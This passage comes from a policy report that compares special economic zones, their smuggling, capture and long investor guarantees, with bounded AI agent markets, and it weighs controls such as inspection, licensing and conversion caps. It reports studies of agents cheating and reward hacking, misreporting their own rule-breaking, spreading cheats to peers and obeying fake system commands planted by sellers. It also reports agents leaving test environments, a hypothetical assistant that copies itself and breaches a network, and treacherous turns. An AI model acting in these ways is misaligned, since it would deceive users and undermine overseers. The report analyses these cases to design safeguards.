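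Governments have a legitimate reason to make such promises. A company can't move a port after building it, so the government can then raise the company's taxes or cancel its permits. Investors who expect this will stay away or demand a much higher return. When Honduras rejoined ICSID, World Bank Group president Ajay Banga said that investors commit money more readily when they know that governments will honour contracts (ICSID, 2026).

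But the promise protects the investor from good changes in the law as well as bad ones. Suppose a zone costs its country $100 million a year in lost tax and other harm, and its guarantee has 30 years left. Repeal would avoid $3 billion of harm, ignoring interest. If the government faces a claim for $1.63 billion and thinks it has a 40 percent chance of losing, the expected cost is about $650 million, and repeal is worthwhile. If the claim is for $10.8 billion, the expected cost at the same odds is $4.3 billion, and the government should leave the zone alone. A very large claim can therefore deter repeal even if the investor later accepts much less, an effect lawyers call regulatory chill. A poor country may be even more cautious than the expected cost suggests, because it could not easily pay if it lost.

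The cost of closing a zone also depends on how arbitrators value the investment. Honduras Próspera wants compensation based on the profits it expected to make instead of the money it spent. Its claim is nearly ten times the $166 million it says it raised. Under this method, an ambitious business plan can make a zone expensive to close before the promoter has built much of it. The arbitrators may still reject the method or discount the plan heavily.

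China's five-year phase-out gave existing firms time to adjust, and it worked because the government had never promised to keep their rules unchanged for 50 years.

### Competing jurisdictions or an escape from democracy?

Bell favors special jurisdictions partly because whole countries are hard to reform. Everyone who would lose from a new national tax code objects to it, while far fewer people object to new rules for one small area. If several areas try different rules, and people and money can move between them, governments will learn which rules attract residents and businesses. According to Cato Unbound, Bell grants that some zones are used for corruption and that zones which only create local privileges may do harm, but he thinks competition separates the good zones from the bad.

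The historian Quinn Slobodian draws nearly the opposite conclusion in *Crack-Up Capitalism* (2023). He traces how libertarian thinkers and investors came to admire places such as Hong Kong and Dubai, where markets flourished without much democracy. On his reading, many promoters of zones want to escape voters who might tax or regulate them, and find it easier to leave a democracy than to persuade people in one. Zones create areas within a country that ordinary politics doesn't reach. Honduras is one of his examples.

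They disagree partly about whom competition serves. A software company can choose between Próspera and Dubai, but a fisherman in Crawfish Rock probably can't move and has no vote in a competition that investors decide. The geographer Sarah Moser made a related objection to Bell's side, that illiberal governments run many of the most advanced projects. Bell replied that sick countries need treatment, just as sick people need a doctor. But patients can usually change doctors, and the investor in Honduras told the country it had to keep the zone's arrangements for 50 years.

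Slobodian's charge fits Próspera fairly well, although an elected Congress created the ZEDEs. Próspera's legal basis followed the dismissal of judges who had ruled against an earlier version, and its guarantees were meant to outlast elections. Honduras Próspera objects that opposition to ZEDEs was never popular, citing a poll in which only 3 percent of Castro's voters named it as a main reason for their vote. But the other voters could have opposed the zones without making that a main reason for their vote.

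The charge fits most other zones less well. A warehouse that defers import duty takes very little from voters, and China was not a democracy when it set up Shenzhen. Bell's argument is strongest where governments can copy good zones and close bad ones, as China could. A guarantee against closure lets a zone survive even if it loses the competition, so Bell's own reasoning counts against guarantees that last as long as Próspera's.

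### What could lock in an agent economy

Delaware's draft bill would let legislators change the rules for every existing AI-run company, which is the opposite of a stability guarantee. But a marketplace could become hard to close even without such a guarantee. Suppose users have bought $500 million of credits in an agent currency. They could lose all of it if the government shut the market, so they would have good reason to lobby or sue to keep the market open. Businesses that had replaced their purchasing staff with agents would have nobody left who knew the suppliers. The operator might also hold the only complete records of who owed what to whom, so a regulator would need its help to wind the market down. If foreign investors owned the operator, an investment treaty might let them claim the profits they had expected, as Honduras Próspera does. These obstacles would grow with the market,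 so a government that waited for clear evidence of harm might find the market too hard to close.

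## How far does evidence about zones apply to software agents?

The evidence about zones concerns containers, factories and officials, and software agents differ from all three. Some differences would make a bounded agent economy harder to control than a zone, while others would make it easier.

### Speed, copies and the missing gate

Smugglers and customs officers work at about the same pace. A smuggler who gets 100 machine parts a day past customs and saves $20 on each makes $730,000 in a year, and officers have the whole year to notice. An agent that exploited a flaw in a currency exchange 1,000 times a minute, gaining $20 each time, would make as much in 37 minutes. The car racket in Hainan went on for more than a year, but in an agent market even a day's delay in noticing the problem could be ruinous.

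Automated monitors can keep up with agents, but sellers also compete on speed. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study of simulated markets, found that agents shopping for customers chose the first offer they received 60 to 100 percent of the time and almost never chose the third. A marketplace that inspected every offer would slow its sellers, who might lose business to sellers on marketplaces that didn't inspect. Zones also compete on fast clearance, but a shipment that clears a day late usually still finds a buyer.

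Copying also makes it easier to cheat on a large scale. A smuggler who learns a trick has to recruit and train other people to spread it, while every copy of an agent that has learned one can use it from the start. Copies can also fail together. Suppose 1,000 separate traders each have a 2 percent chance of cheating. About 20 will cheat, so a compensation fund that can cover 50 cases is more than enough. If the traders are instead 1,000 copies of one agent, with a 2 percent chance of a shared flaw that makes them all cheat, the average is still 20. Usually none of them will cheat, but if the flaw is present, all 1,000 will, and the fund will cover only a twentieth of the cases.

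Copying also helps inspectors. A marketplace can put a copy of an agent through a thousand trial runs before licensing it, which customs can't do with a trading company. Tomašev and colleagues note that copies of one model may work together with less conflict than people do. This is useful in a team, but it might also make collusion easier.

The lack of a physical gate matters more for data than for money. A missing container leaves a gap in a zone's stock records, but if an agent sends out a customer list in an ordinary message, the original list is still there. Money is more like cargo because one balance falls when another rises, so the evidence on smuggling is a better guide to leaks of money than to leaks of data.

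A digital boundary can also be tighter than a fence. If all the agents run on the operator's computers, the operator can check every message. But if they run on their principals' computers, two agents can meet in the market and finish their deal outside it.

### Complete records and the power to pause

In the earlier container example, customs opened 10 percent of containers, noticed half the frauds in them, and so caught 5 percent of all frauds. A marketplace that logs every action can examine all of them. If its monitor also detects half the frauds, it catches 50 percent, enough to make most cheating unprofitable. But if cheats disguise their actions so well that the monitor detects one fraud in 20, it catches 5 percent, the same share as customs.

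The usefulness of a log therefore depends largely on whether fraud is visible in it. A job falsely labelled as medical research may look just like a real one. Legal avoidance is harder still to control, because even a complete and accurate log of the furniture maker's payments to its zone subsidiary would be of little help.

So far, agents that misbehave have mostly left evidence. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection from an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes 25 cases that combined overreach with deception, and 5 in which the agent took steps that could have fooled its user even on closer review. No agent in these incidents took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident. However, the collection might be missing cases in which an agent erased its traces.

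Monitors also miss some cheating, so AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, treats its own counts as lower bounds. It has also warned that more capable models could cheat in ways that are harder to detect, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

Operators have a clearer advantage in their power to pause agents. An operator can stop an agent for an hour and restart it, and the principal loses only an hour's trade, whereas a government that closes a factory puts people out of work and may have to defend the decision in court. The operator can also refuse entry to a particular model or cap what an agent can spend. Ordinary markets already have simple versions of such limits. PYMNTS's *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off* (2026) describes the brokerage Robinhood's plan to let agents trade from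 a separate account that the customer funds. If the agent can't borrow, it can't lose more than the customer put in. Customers approve each order by default, but they will be able to let the agent trade alone.

Changing how an agent behaves is less reliable than stopping it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. The models cheated in 33.0 percent of runs when the instructions didn't prohibit it, and in 8.5 percent when the instructions listed prohibited behaviour and warned that cheating meant failure. Stricter instructions led four models to cheat more. An operator therefore can't rely on agents to obey a rule just because it is in their instructions, much as a government can't rely on firms to obey zone law just because they have read it.

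### A market in several countries or none

A zone's host government can send police to the site. An agent marketplace also depends on people and computers in physical places, but if its operator, servers and users are in different countries, no single government can send police to all of them.

When more governments are involved, more of them could stop part of the market. At Shwe Kokko, Myanmar's generals protected the militia, but Thailand arrested the developer. However, if one country shuts down a digital operator's servers, the operator may be able to rent others elsewhere by the next day. Kings Romans could not have done the same with its 10,000 hectares of land in Laos. Changing the market's rules is harder than stopping part of it, because the governments must either agree with each other or persuade the operator.

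Even a government with jurisdiction over a company may be unsure whether its law covers what the company's agents did. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that agents at OpenAI and Anthropic left test environments and reached outside systems in 2026, and that the European Union planned formal investigations. According to Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act applies, and some argue that an exemption for research covers this kind of testing. Próspera was clearly on Honduran territory, and Honduras still couldn't close the zone. Several governments with disputed powers will probably fail more often than a single government with clear territory.

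### How agents behave in test markets

The simulation by Bansal and colleagues had up to 100 agents shopping for customers and 300 selling for businesses. A customer might want certain Mexican dishes from a restaurant with live music. The researchers measured the customer's gain from a purchase as:

gain = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't, and the value is set at twice the average price of the items. If a meal costs $12 on average, its value is $24. A customer who gets the right meal for $10 gains $14, and a customer who wanted music but pays $10 for a meal at a restaurant without it loses $10.

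When the search tool showed agents the three businesses that matched best, the strongest models came close to the highest possible total gain. They did worse when they had to write their own search queries. Longer lists of results didn't help, and increasing the number of results from 3 to 100 reduced the total gain by 4 percent with OpenAI's GPT-4o and by 65 percent with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

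Some businesses in the simulation tried to manipulate the shoppers with fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors, or text that imitated a system command. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of this. GPT-4o and two smaller open models often sent every payment to the business that used fake commands. A false certificate of origin can mislead a customs officer, but zones offer no precedent for a document that makes the officer follow instructions written in it.

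These models date from 2025, and newer ones may resist better. The simulated market also had no memory, so no business could learn from one round how to cheat in the next. Smuggling and tax avoidance in zones developed through this kind of learning.

Two trials by Anthropic used real people and goods. In *Project Deal* (2026), run in December 2025, agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees, each with $100 to spend. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without consulting anyone. The researchers ran four versions of the market in all, and in two of them they randomly assigned each person a strong or a weak model. For the same item, the strong model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, which is a lot when the median price was $12. People with the weak model didn't seem to notice. Participants rated deals by both models as equally fair, and of the 28 who had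 each model once, 11 preferred what the weak one had got them.

In the second trial, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices sent agents to exchange books. After a five-minute chat, agents ranked 61 percent of pairs of books in the same order as their owners did, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing. The agents traded well, but the results fell short, mainly because the agents knew too little about what people wanted. When the researchers reran the markets with different models and instructions, the choice of model affected negotiating results more than the instructions did. In the first trial, telling an agent to bargain hard had also made no significant difference.

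The owner of a bakery next to a zone can see that the rent has gone up and complain to a politician. If people can't tell that their agents are getting them bad deals, an agent market could harm many of them without provoking complaints. Small losses would add up quickly, because Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to negotiate far more often than people do. Someone who lost $2.50 on each of 20 deals a day would lose $18,250 in a year.

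Neither trial provides much evidence about evasion, because Anthropic tested its own models on its own staff, who were trading with colleagues and had little reason to cheat.

### Old incentives and new misbehaviour

The people who run the agents have the same reasons to cheat as smugglers, and agents can make cheating cheaper. In the container example, the smuggler had other costs of $50,000 and broke even when customs caught 7.5 percent of shipments. If agents could cut those costs to $1,000, customs would have to catch almost 10 percent to remove the profit.

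But agents also break rules when nobody has asked them to, which doesn't fit the smuggling model. In what researchers call reward hacking, an agent gets credit for a task by exploiting a flaw in how the task is checked. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and each variant runs five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one example, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

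Of 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 percent of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8 percent. If agents in a market carried out a million such tasks, they would cheat 8,000 times at the lower rate and 628,000 times at the higher one. Everyday rates are probably lower, because a test has to include an opportunity to cheat and many real tasks don't. The scenarios don't measure how agents trade with each other.

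Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) reports the view that such a model would be more worrying where more is at stake. InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) offers some support. It mentions an Anthropic study from August in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously in other ways.

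Testers at the UK's AISI also found cheating in leading models. They gave five models cybersecurity tests without prompting them to cheat, and all five broke the rules. When asked about it afterwards, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. A marketplace therefore can't rely on agents to report their own cheating.

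Cheating can also spread from one agent to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. After seeing a teammate's successful cheat, 94 percent cheated. After seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected, 34 percent still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

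In Vaid's experiments, an instance of cheating in the shared record gave other agents an example to copy, even when the entry was marked as rejected. Among human smugglers, by contrast, news of an arrest tends to frighten others. Tomašev and colleagues want a ledger of every agent's actions for overseers to read. If the agents could read it too, they might learn to cheat from it.

Fines can still reduce behaviour that nobody asked for, but only by influencing which model the principal chooses. Suppose a regulator catches half of all cheats and fines the principal $100 for each one caught. The principal expects to pay 40 cents per run with a model that cheats in 0.8 percent of runs, and $31.40 with one that cheats in 62.8 percent, so it has a strong reason to choose the first. But if each cheat earns the principal $60, more than the expected fine of $50, it will prefer the model that cheats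 more. The principal can also truthfully say that it never told the agent to break a rule.

Customs officers in Hainan inspect traders with good records less often. A principal's record would be a weaker guide for agents, because an honest firm can install a new model that cheats. The model's own record would matter at least as much.

### What nobody has observed

Gaps in the evidence on zones affect estimates of benefits and abuses differently. Failed zones leave little data, so average benefits are probably smaller than they look. Smuggling schemes, however, become known mainly when they fail. Lai Changxing's operation in Xiamen is famous because the government broke it up, while smugglers who were never caught can't be counted.

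The gap in evidence is even larger for agents, because nobody has yet observed a large bounded agent economy. Anthropic's trials involved small groups of colleagues. Ruan (2026) reports in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, attracted more than 770,000 registered agents, of which about 90,700 were active over three weeks. But Moltbook is not a market with its own trading rules and a controlled boundary. Tomašev and colleagues say their design for a gated market is meant for a future network of agents, not today's.

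Reports from everyday use of agents are biased toward failures, unlike studies of successful zones, because people rarely post about an agent that did its job. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified public complaints about agents and classes 121 as severe. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these complaints without knowing how many tasks went well.

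Similar gaps in the evidence could appear once bounded agent markets exist. A company may quietly close trials that fail and publish only the successful ones. Regulators would then learn about agent markets mainly from the operators with the best results.

### Grading the findings

Each grade below depends on what causes the effect in zones. A finding carries over strongly if it rests on human incentives that software doesn't change, partly if an important step works differently for agents, and weakly if it depends on cargo, distance or local labour. A strong grade means we should expect the same kind of effect, but not necessarily one of the same size.

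| Finding from zones | Carries over | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| People cheat at the boundary when the gain exceeds the risk | Strongly | The gain still goes to a human principal, and agents can make cheating cheaper |
| Firms move a registration or a profit without moving their business | Strongly | Software has no factory to leave behind |
| An operator protects the tenants that pay it | Strongly | A fee on every sale gives a marketplace the same motive |
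| Long guarantees make a zone expensive to close | Strongly, if a government gives one | An investor's legal claim doesn't depend on what it built |
| Business inside a zone may have moved from outside | Strongly | Agents may make purchases that people would have made anyway |
| Corrupt officials let smugglers through | Partly | Outsiders could check a complete log, but whoever controls the monitor can still weaken it |
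| A government can try out rules in a zone and then adopt them nationally | Partly | The agents may change before the trial ends |
| Countries with more zones export more fakes | Weakly | The link may not be causal, and it concerns physical goods |
| Benefits reach nearby firms and fade with distance | Weakly | They depend on commuting, local suppliers and shared roads |
| States with weak courts open more zones | Weakly | An agent market can serve a country whose government never invited it |

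Experience with zones is a better guide to how an agent market might fail than to how much good it would do. Most of the strong grades are for evidence about failures, while evidence about the main benefits of zones gets a weak one. Evasion and capture need only people who want money, so they could also occur in an agent market. The gains near Chinese zones came from new factories, but agents may buy from suppliers anywhere, so similar local gains may not follow.

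The grade for guarantees is the easiest to dispute. An operator with no assets or staff in a country might struggle to show that it had invested there, which would make its claim weaker than Próspera's. But an operator that had built data centres in the country would not have this problem.

Trials of new rules could have deserved a strong grade, since a marketplace can test a rule faster and more cheaply than Shenzhen could, but the results may not last. Chinese workers in 1986 were much like those who had signed Shenzhen's first fixed-term contracts a few years earlier. But Bansal and colleagues published their simulation in October 2025, and developers had replaced the leading models in it by the end of 2026. A rule that worked in a two-year trial might therefore have to govern agents that were not in the trial.

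## Which controls have kept zones answerable, and what would they be for agents?

Governments have tried to keep zones answerable by inspecting them, licensing their tenants, sharing records, separating the operator from the regulator and setting expiry dates. Few studies compare a zone before and after a government introduced one of these controls. Most of the evidence comes from individual cases and governments' own accounts.

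### The OECD's code for clean zones

In October 2019 the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, adopted a non-binding recommendation on countering illicit trade through free trade zones. It asks governments to give their authorities certain legal powers and to encourage zones to adopt a voluntary Code of Conduct for Clean Free Trade Zones. Under the code, zones should let authorities inspect goods and documents, keep digital records, announce new activities in advance, exclude firms that can't give customs the necessary assurances, and encourage electronic payments, which leave a trail. RUSI's *OECD's Code of Conduct*, a summary from a British security think tank, calls the code the only set of international standards for preventing crime in zones.

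All 38 OECD members and the European Union have signed up to the recommendation, but a progress report by the OECD (2025) shows that they have done much less to apply it. Only 20 of the 39 answered its survey, and 12 of those had zones or laws to which the recommendation applied.

| What the government reports | Number of the 12 |
|---|---|
| Authorities may demand documents and check goods at any time | 12 |
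| Authorities supervise the perimeter and the gates | 10 |
| A contact point exchanges information with other countries | 8 |
| The law bars people convicted of economic crimes from operating in zones | 6 |
| Zones have implemented the code | 6 |
| The government has taken steps to get zones to adopt the code | 4 |

The recommendation does not explain the top row, because the laws governments cited are older. Uptake is lowest for the code, which was the new part. Some answers are also hard to interpret. For example, the UK said in the survey that it would consider implementing the code once its zones were better established, although its bidding rules for new freeports had already made the code mandatory.

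France, Hungary, Israel and Switzerland replied that they had no free trade zones as the recommendation defines them. The definition excludes customs warehouses and temporary storage, so a government can have places that store goods duty-free and still have nothing to report. A company could respond the same way to a rule for "agent marketplaces" by calling its market a messaging service.

None of the governments behind the worst cases had signed up, including those of Laos, Myanmar and Panama, home of the large Colón Free Zone. In July 2026 Panama's foreign ministry rejected an international business alliance's accusations of illicit trade there (La Prensa, *Cancillería rechaza acusaciones de comercio ilícito en la Zona Libre de*, 2026). Four months later the head of Panama's own financial intelligence unit asked the zone's firms to make their transactions easier to trace and to watch for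 money laundering (La Estrella de Panamá, *Director de la UAF pide mayor trazabilidad en operaciones de la*, 2026).

### What a certificate is worth

Zones can also ask an outside auditor to certify that they follow the code. Under the OECD's (2022) rules for the scheme, the auditor must check a sample of at least five files where a requirement concerns individual records. Five files are enough to catch routine cheating but not occasional cheating. If 10 percent of the files are false, a random sample of five has a 41 percent chance of including a false one. If 2 percent are false, the chance is about 10 percent, and the auditor would need to check 149 files to raise it to 95 percent.

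Barcelona's free zone received the first certificate in March 2025, after a pilot audit found nothing wrong. Two Costa Rican zones, Coyol and La Lima, had also joined the pilot. The programme of an OECD forum a year later included another award ceremony (OECD, 2026), so more than one of the world's over 6,000 zones may now be certified.

Barcelona was already subject to European customs law and wanted the publicity. Its managers describe certification as a way to strengthen the international credibility of free zones (Consorci de la Zona Franca de Barcelona, *Barcelona defends at the OECD an innovative and responsible free zone model*, 2026). That is a sensible reason for a clean zone to apply, but a zone that earns its rent from fraudsters would not apply. The certificate therefore does more to help outsiders recognise good zones than to improve bad ones.

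The World Free Zones Organization has a separate scheme that lets anyone anonymously report a certified zone for breaking the OECD code, according to HSE Review, a trade publication. This addresses the problem of small samples, because a warehouse worker who sees false labels every day could tell an auditor which five files to open.

### Inspection and records

The right to inspect has worked where officers had the means to use it. Police could enter the scam compound at Clark in the Philippines. In the Golden Triangle, fraud thrived until Laos sent in hundreds of officials.

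Inspection doesn't necessarily drive honest firms away. The WCO reports that zone operators and businesses repeatedly said at its workshops in 2018 and 2019 that zones would be more likely to succeed if customs were more involved. They were talking to customs officials, so the report may overstate their support. But a survey cited by Aliu and colleagues found that most zones offer customs clearance on site within a day, so having officers present doesn't have to mean long delays.

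Those officers use records to decide where to look. In the UK, the body responsible for a free zone must keep an electronic record of goods and activities and produce it when the tax authority asks. The firms inside must keep their own, more detailed records, so a firm hiding a missing container has to make two sets of records agree. Tax officials also review the data by hand and use the errors they find to decide whom to check. *Why Do Countries Export Fakes?* supports this approach by finding that economies with better shipment tracing export a smaller share of fakes, although this is only a correlation.

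Shared records matter most when the harm falls on a country other than the zone's host. The importing country that lost $35 on each relabelled bicycle had good reason to investigate, but the evidence was in the zone's files. Only half of the 12 governments in the OECD survey said they share financial and administrative information with other countries for purposes like this.

### Who issues the licence

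Under the OECD's certification scheme, public authorities approve, renew and revoke each firm's licence, while the zone's management keeps the register and checks that firms do only what their licences allow. This stops the management from admitting whomever it likes or keeping a firm merely because it pays its rent.

Checks on a firm's owners are weaker in practice. Three of the 12 governments have no law that keeps people convicted of economic crimes out of zones. Türkiye's rule comes from a law on terrorist financing and covers only people whose assets the country has frozen for that reason. Even a strict ban would miss a criminal who registers the firm in a cousin's name. Zhao Wei kept his lease in the Golden Triangle after the US Treasury sanctioned him.

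The United States divides responsibility for zones between two agencies. A board in the Commerce Department designates a zone, but the customs agency must activate it before it can open, and then supervises it. All other federal, state and local law still applies. The government's own 2018 review of the whole programme found that the risk was low. In Costa Rica, the OECD lists the agency that promotes foreign trade as the lead institution for zones. Customs officers can still inspect zones under their own powers, but the lead agency has a reason to avoid upsetting investors.

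The way a zone authority is funded can undermine a separation of roles that looks sound on an organisation chart. Aliu and colleagues report that Egypt charges some zone firms 1 percent of their turnover instead of profit tax, and that the zone authority keeps the money. An authority funded this way loses income whenever it expels a busy tenant. The case for separating the two roles rests mostly on such incentives and on the contrast between the Philippines and Laos, which also differ in many other ways.

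### Expiry dates

An expiry date is useful mainly because it changes what happens when politicians do nothing. The ZEDEs stayed in Honduras's constitution because Congress never gave the second approval needed to remove them. If the amendment that allowed them had been due to expire, the same inaction would have ended them. But an expiry date does not cancel a separate promise to investors, so a government that sets a 10-year limit and signs a 50-year guarantee may still face a claim from investors.

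Aliu and colleagues advise governments to put time limits on tax breaks and evaluate them regularly. China's phase-out of its 15 percent rate shows that a fixed schedule can work. Elsewhere, firms often keep some or all of the benefit after the deadline, because a reduced rate follows the full exemption or because owners can start again with a new company. There seems to be no good study of whether zones with expiry dates do better than zones without them.

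### What sandboxes add

A regulatory sandbox combines several of these controls, since the regulator chooses the firms, agrees on safeguards with each one and ends the test on a set date. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first well-known sandbox in 2016. In its 2017 report on lessons learned, it said 146 firms had applied to the first two rounds. It accepted 50 of them, and 41 went on to test. About 90 percent of the firms that completed a test in the first round were moving towards a wider launch.

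The regulator was evaluating its own sandbox, so an outside study is more useful. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, compared firms' funding before and after they entered the sandbox with the funding of firms that did not enter. Entry was associated with a 15 percent increase in the capital firms raised and a 50 percent increase in their probability of raising any, which would raise a 20 percent chance to 30 percent. The regulator had selected firms for being innovative and ready to test, and investors may have liked them for the same reasons, so some of the increase might have happened anyway.

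Both results measure what firms gained. For a bounded agent economy, we would need to know whether the sandbox protected customers better than ordinary regulation would have, and neither result measures that. The scale is also very different, and officials who can design safeguards by hand for 41 firms can't do so for a million agents.

The AI sandboxes required by the EU's AI Act should eventually provide closer evidence. As adopted in 2024, the act gave each member state until 2 August 2026 to have at least one in operation. Spain began early and selected 12 high-risk AI systems for a trial in 2025. A sandbox that opened on the deadline would have run for only four months by December 2026, too short to show much about harm.

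A company in an EU sandbox escapes fines under the act if it follows the agreed plan in good faith, but it remains liable for damage to other people. Delaware's draft, by contrast, would keep most victims from holding the owner liable.

### The same controls in an agent market

| Control | Who would run it | What it would cost users |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection without notice | A public regulator with its own engineers | Some delay, and exposure of trading strategies to officials |
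| Licence for each agent, tied to a verified owner | A public registry | No anonymous agents, and a wait before new ones can trade |
| Shared transaction records | The marketplace, with a copy the regulator controls | Storage costs and less privacy |
| Separate regulator | An agency whose budget doesn't rise with sales | A levy or taxes, and slower decisions |
| Expiry date | The legislature | Less investment, because firms can't count on renewal |
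| Cap on conversion | The banks and exchanges that handle ordinary money | Delays for large honest payments |

An inspector in an agent market could pose as a customer at almost no cost, which customs officers can rarely do. If 1 percent of selling agents mislead buyers, 500 test purchases from randomly chosen sellers would find about five of them on average. The inspector's agents would have to look like ordinary buyers, or sellers would learn to behave well only when inspected.

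Licences raise a problem that zones don't have, because an agent can change overnight when its principal installs a new model. If the registry had to approve each change and took three days, a firm that updated its agent monthly would spend 36 days a year waiting. It could keep the old model running in the meantime, unless the update fixed a dangerous fault. The registry might therefore approve each model once, let any licensed principal switch to it, and separately examine only the agents that can move large sums. Businesses in zones seem to tolerate some waiting. In the survey that Aliu and colleagues cite, over 70 percent of zones registered new businesses in fewer than ten days, but an agent set up for one afternoon's shopping could not wait that long.

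The separate regulator seems the hardest of these controls to do without, because an operator that runs inspection, licensing and records itself can weaken all three. Expiry dates are easy to write into a law, but they work only if the legislature gets accurate evidence before it votes.

### A company for agents to lose

A court can also control a firm by seizing its assets, but only if the firm has assets and the court knows which firm to pursue. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose to meet both conditions for agents with an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. Like any company, it could hold property, make contracts and be sued.

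A hypothetical story set in 2030 illustrates the difficulty of tracing a decision to one agent. A householder lets an assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, which consult agents built by other companies, and the home network ends up using a defence contractor's network without permission. By the time the FBI calls, some of the agents no longer exist and nobody can say which one made the decision.

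Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that the FBI would need to know. "Thin" identity connects an action to a human who can answer for it. "Thick" identity picks out the agent itself, as a lasting unit with stable goals, so that a penalty falls on the agent that misbehaved. They think thin identity won't be enough, because agents increasingly make decisions that no human reviews.

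An A-corp would provide thin identity through a digital certificate. The human owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which would use it to sign contracts and spend the company's money. The manager could give other agents narrower permissions, such as the right to spend up to $500 on computing. Actions taken without the certificate would not legally bind the company, so a seller or a bank would insist on seeing it. The certificate could then be traced to the registered owner.

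Arbel and colleagues argue that thick identity would develop by itself. Agents need money and computing power to achieve almost anything, and the A-corp would hold both. A manager that gave broad permissions to an agent with different goals could lose everything, so it would delegate carefully and audit its subordinates. A-corps that delegated badly would run out of money. In time, most surviving A-corps would behave like a single agent with consistent goals and something to lose, and would therefore take precautions to avoid paying damages.

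Whether an A-corp is deterred depends heavily on how much it has to lose. The earlier scheme earns $30,000 and has a 10 percent chance of causing $5 million of damage, so an A-corp would need more than $300,000 at risk to be deterred from it. If the damage occurred, victims would still be $4.7 million short. A compulsory deposit of more than $300,000 would deter this scheme, but it would also keep out most small businesses.

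The certificate also works only where the other side can refuse to deal without it, as with contracts and payments. An agent can break into a network without one. In the 2030 story, the agents got in with default passwords, and the contractor's equipment would not have checked which company they represented. Investigators might still find the owner through the computing the agents used, provided the agents had bought it from a seller that kept records.

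Arbel and colleagues answer the charge that they treat software as a person by saying that their reasoning is practical and does not depend on whether AIs are conscious. But it does depend on whether an agent protects its assets. Some agents cheat without being asked to, which suggests that developers don't fully control whether an agent will protect its assets.

They also consider "treacherous turns", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and turns against people once it is powerful enough. An A-corp could make this worse, because it lets an AI legally accumulate money and computing power. Selection wouldn't help, because an AI waiting to turn would run its company very well. A related worry is that A-corps could come to own so much of the economy that people gradually lose influence over it, even if no A-corp breaks the law. Humans would formally hold the shares, but an owner who doesn't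 understand what the company does may not control it.

The proposal looks more useful for finding an owner and holding a deposit than for giving agents good incentives. It would also have to be compulsory. Arbel and colleagues expect voluntary adoption to be insufficient, and the agents that most need an identifiable owner are the least likely to adopt it voluntarily.

### How much can leave before anyone notices

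A cap on conversion doesn't depend on an agent's motives. Suppose a marketplace lets agents convert at most $1 million a day into ordinary money, and the regulator discovers misuse after three days and stops it at once. At most $3 million can have left:

maximum loss = daily cap × days until someone stops it

| Daily cap | Stopped after 1 day | Stopped after 3 days | Stopped after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
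| $100,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 | $3 million |
| $1 million | $1 million | $3 million | $30 million |
| $10 million | $10 million | $30 million | $300 million |

Halving the delay reduces the maximum loss by as much as halving the cap, but it does less harm to honest users. If they want to convert $4 million a day, a daily cap of $1 million turns away $3 million of that. With faster detection, the regulator could instead allow $1 million every six hours. Honest users could then convert the full $4 million, and if the regulator stopped misuse within six hours, at most $1 million could leave.

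Agents are fast, so under a daily cap one could convert the whole $1 million in the first minute, and a regulator that noticed within an hour would be too late to stop it. If the cap resets at midnight, $4 million could leave between noon on Monday and noon on Thursday, because that period includes parts of four calendar days. The exchange should therefore apply the cap to any 24-hour period. The cap must also apply to the market as a whole, because under a limit of $10,000 per account, someone with 500 accounts could convert $5 million a day.

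All of this assumes that the exchange is the only way for money to leave the market. Suppose agents can also buy gift cards inside the market, which people resell for cash, and nobody counts the cards. If $5 million a day leaves through gift cards, the loss after three days is $18 million instead of $3 million. The daily amount could also exceed $5 million, so the regulator can no longer say what the worst case is. The misuse could also last longer than three days, because an alarm on the exchange won't go off if the misuse happens elsewhere. Lowering the official cap could then make things worse by sending more users to the gift cards.

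Even a perfect cap limits only how much money leaves, not the damage it does. An agent could spend $1,000 on rented computing and use it to attack a hospital. A cap also doesn't stop data leaks, so an operator would need separate controls on what agents may buy and send, such as the approval gate in *Distributional AGI Safety*.

### When one country refuses

A government can use several of these controls alone: it can inspect operators on its territory, put an expiry date on its own law and cap what its banks convert. It needs other governments' help to identify an owner abroad, seize assets held there, keep an expelled agent from returning and apply one cap to a market with exits in several countries.

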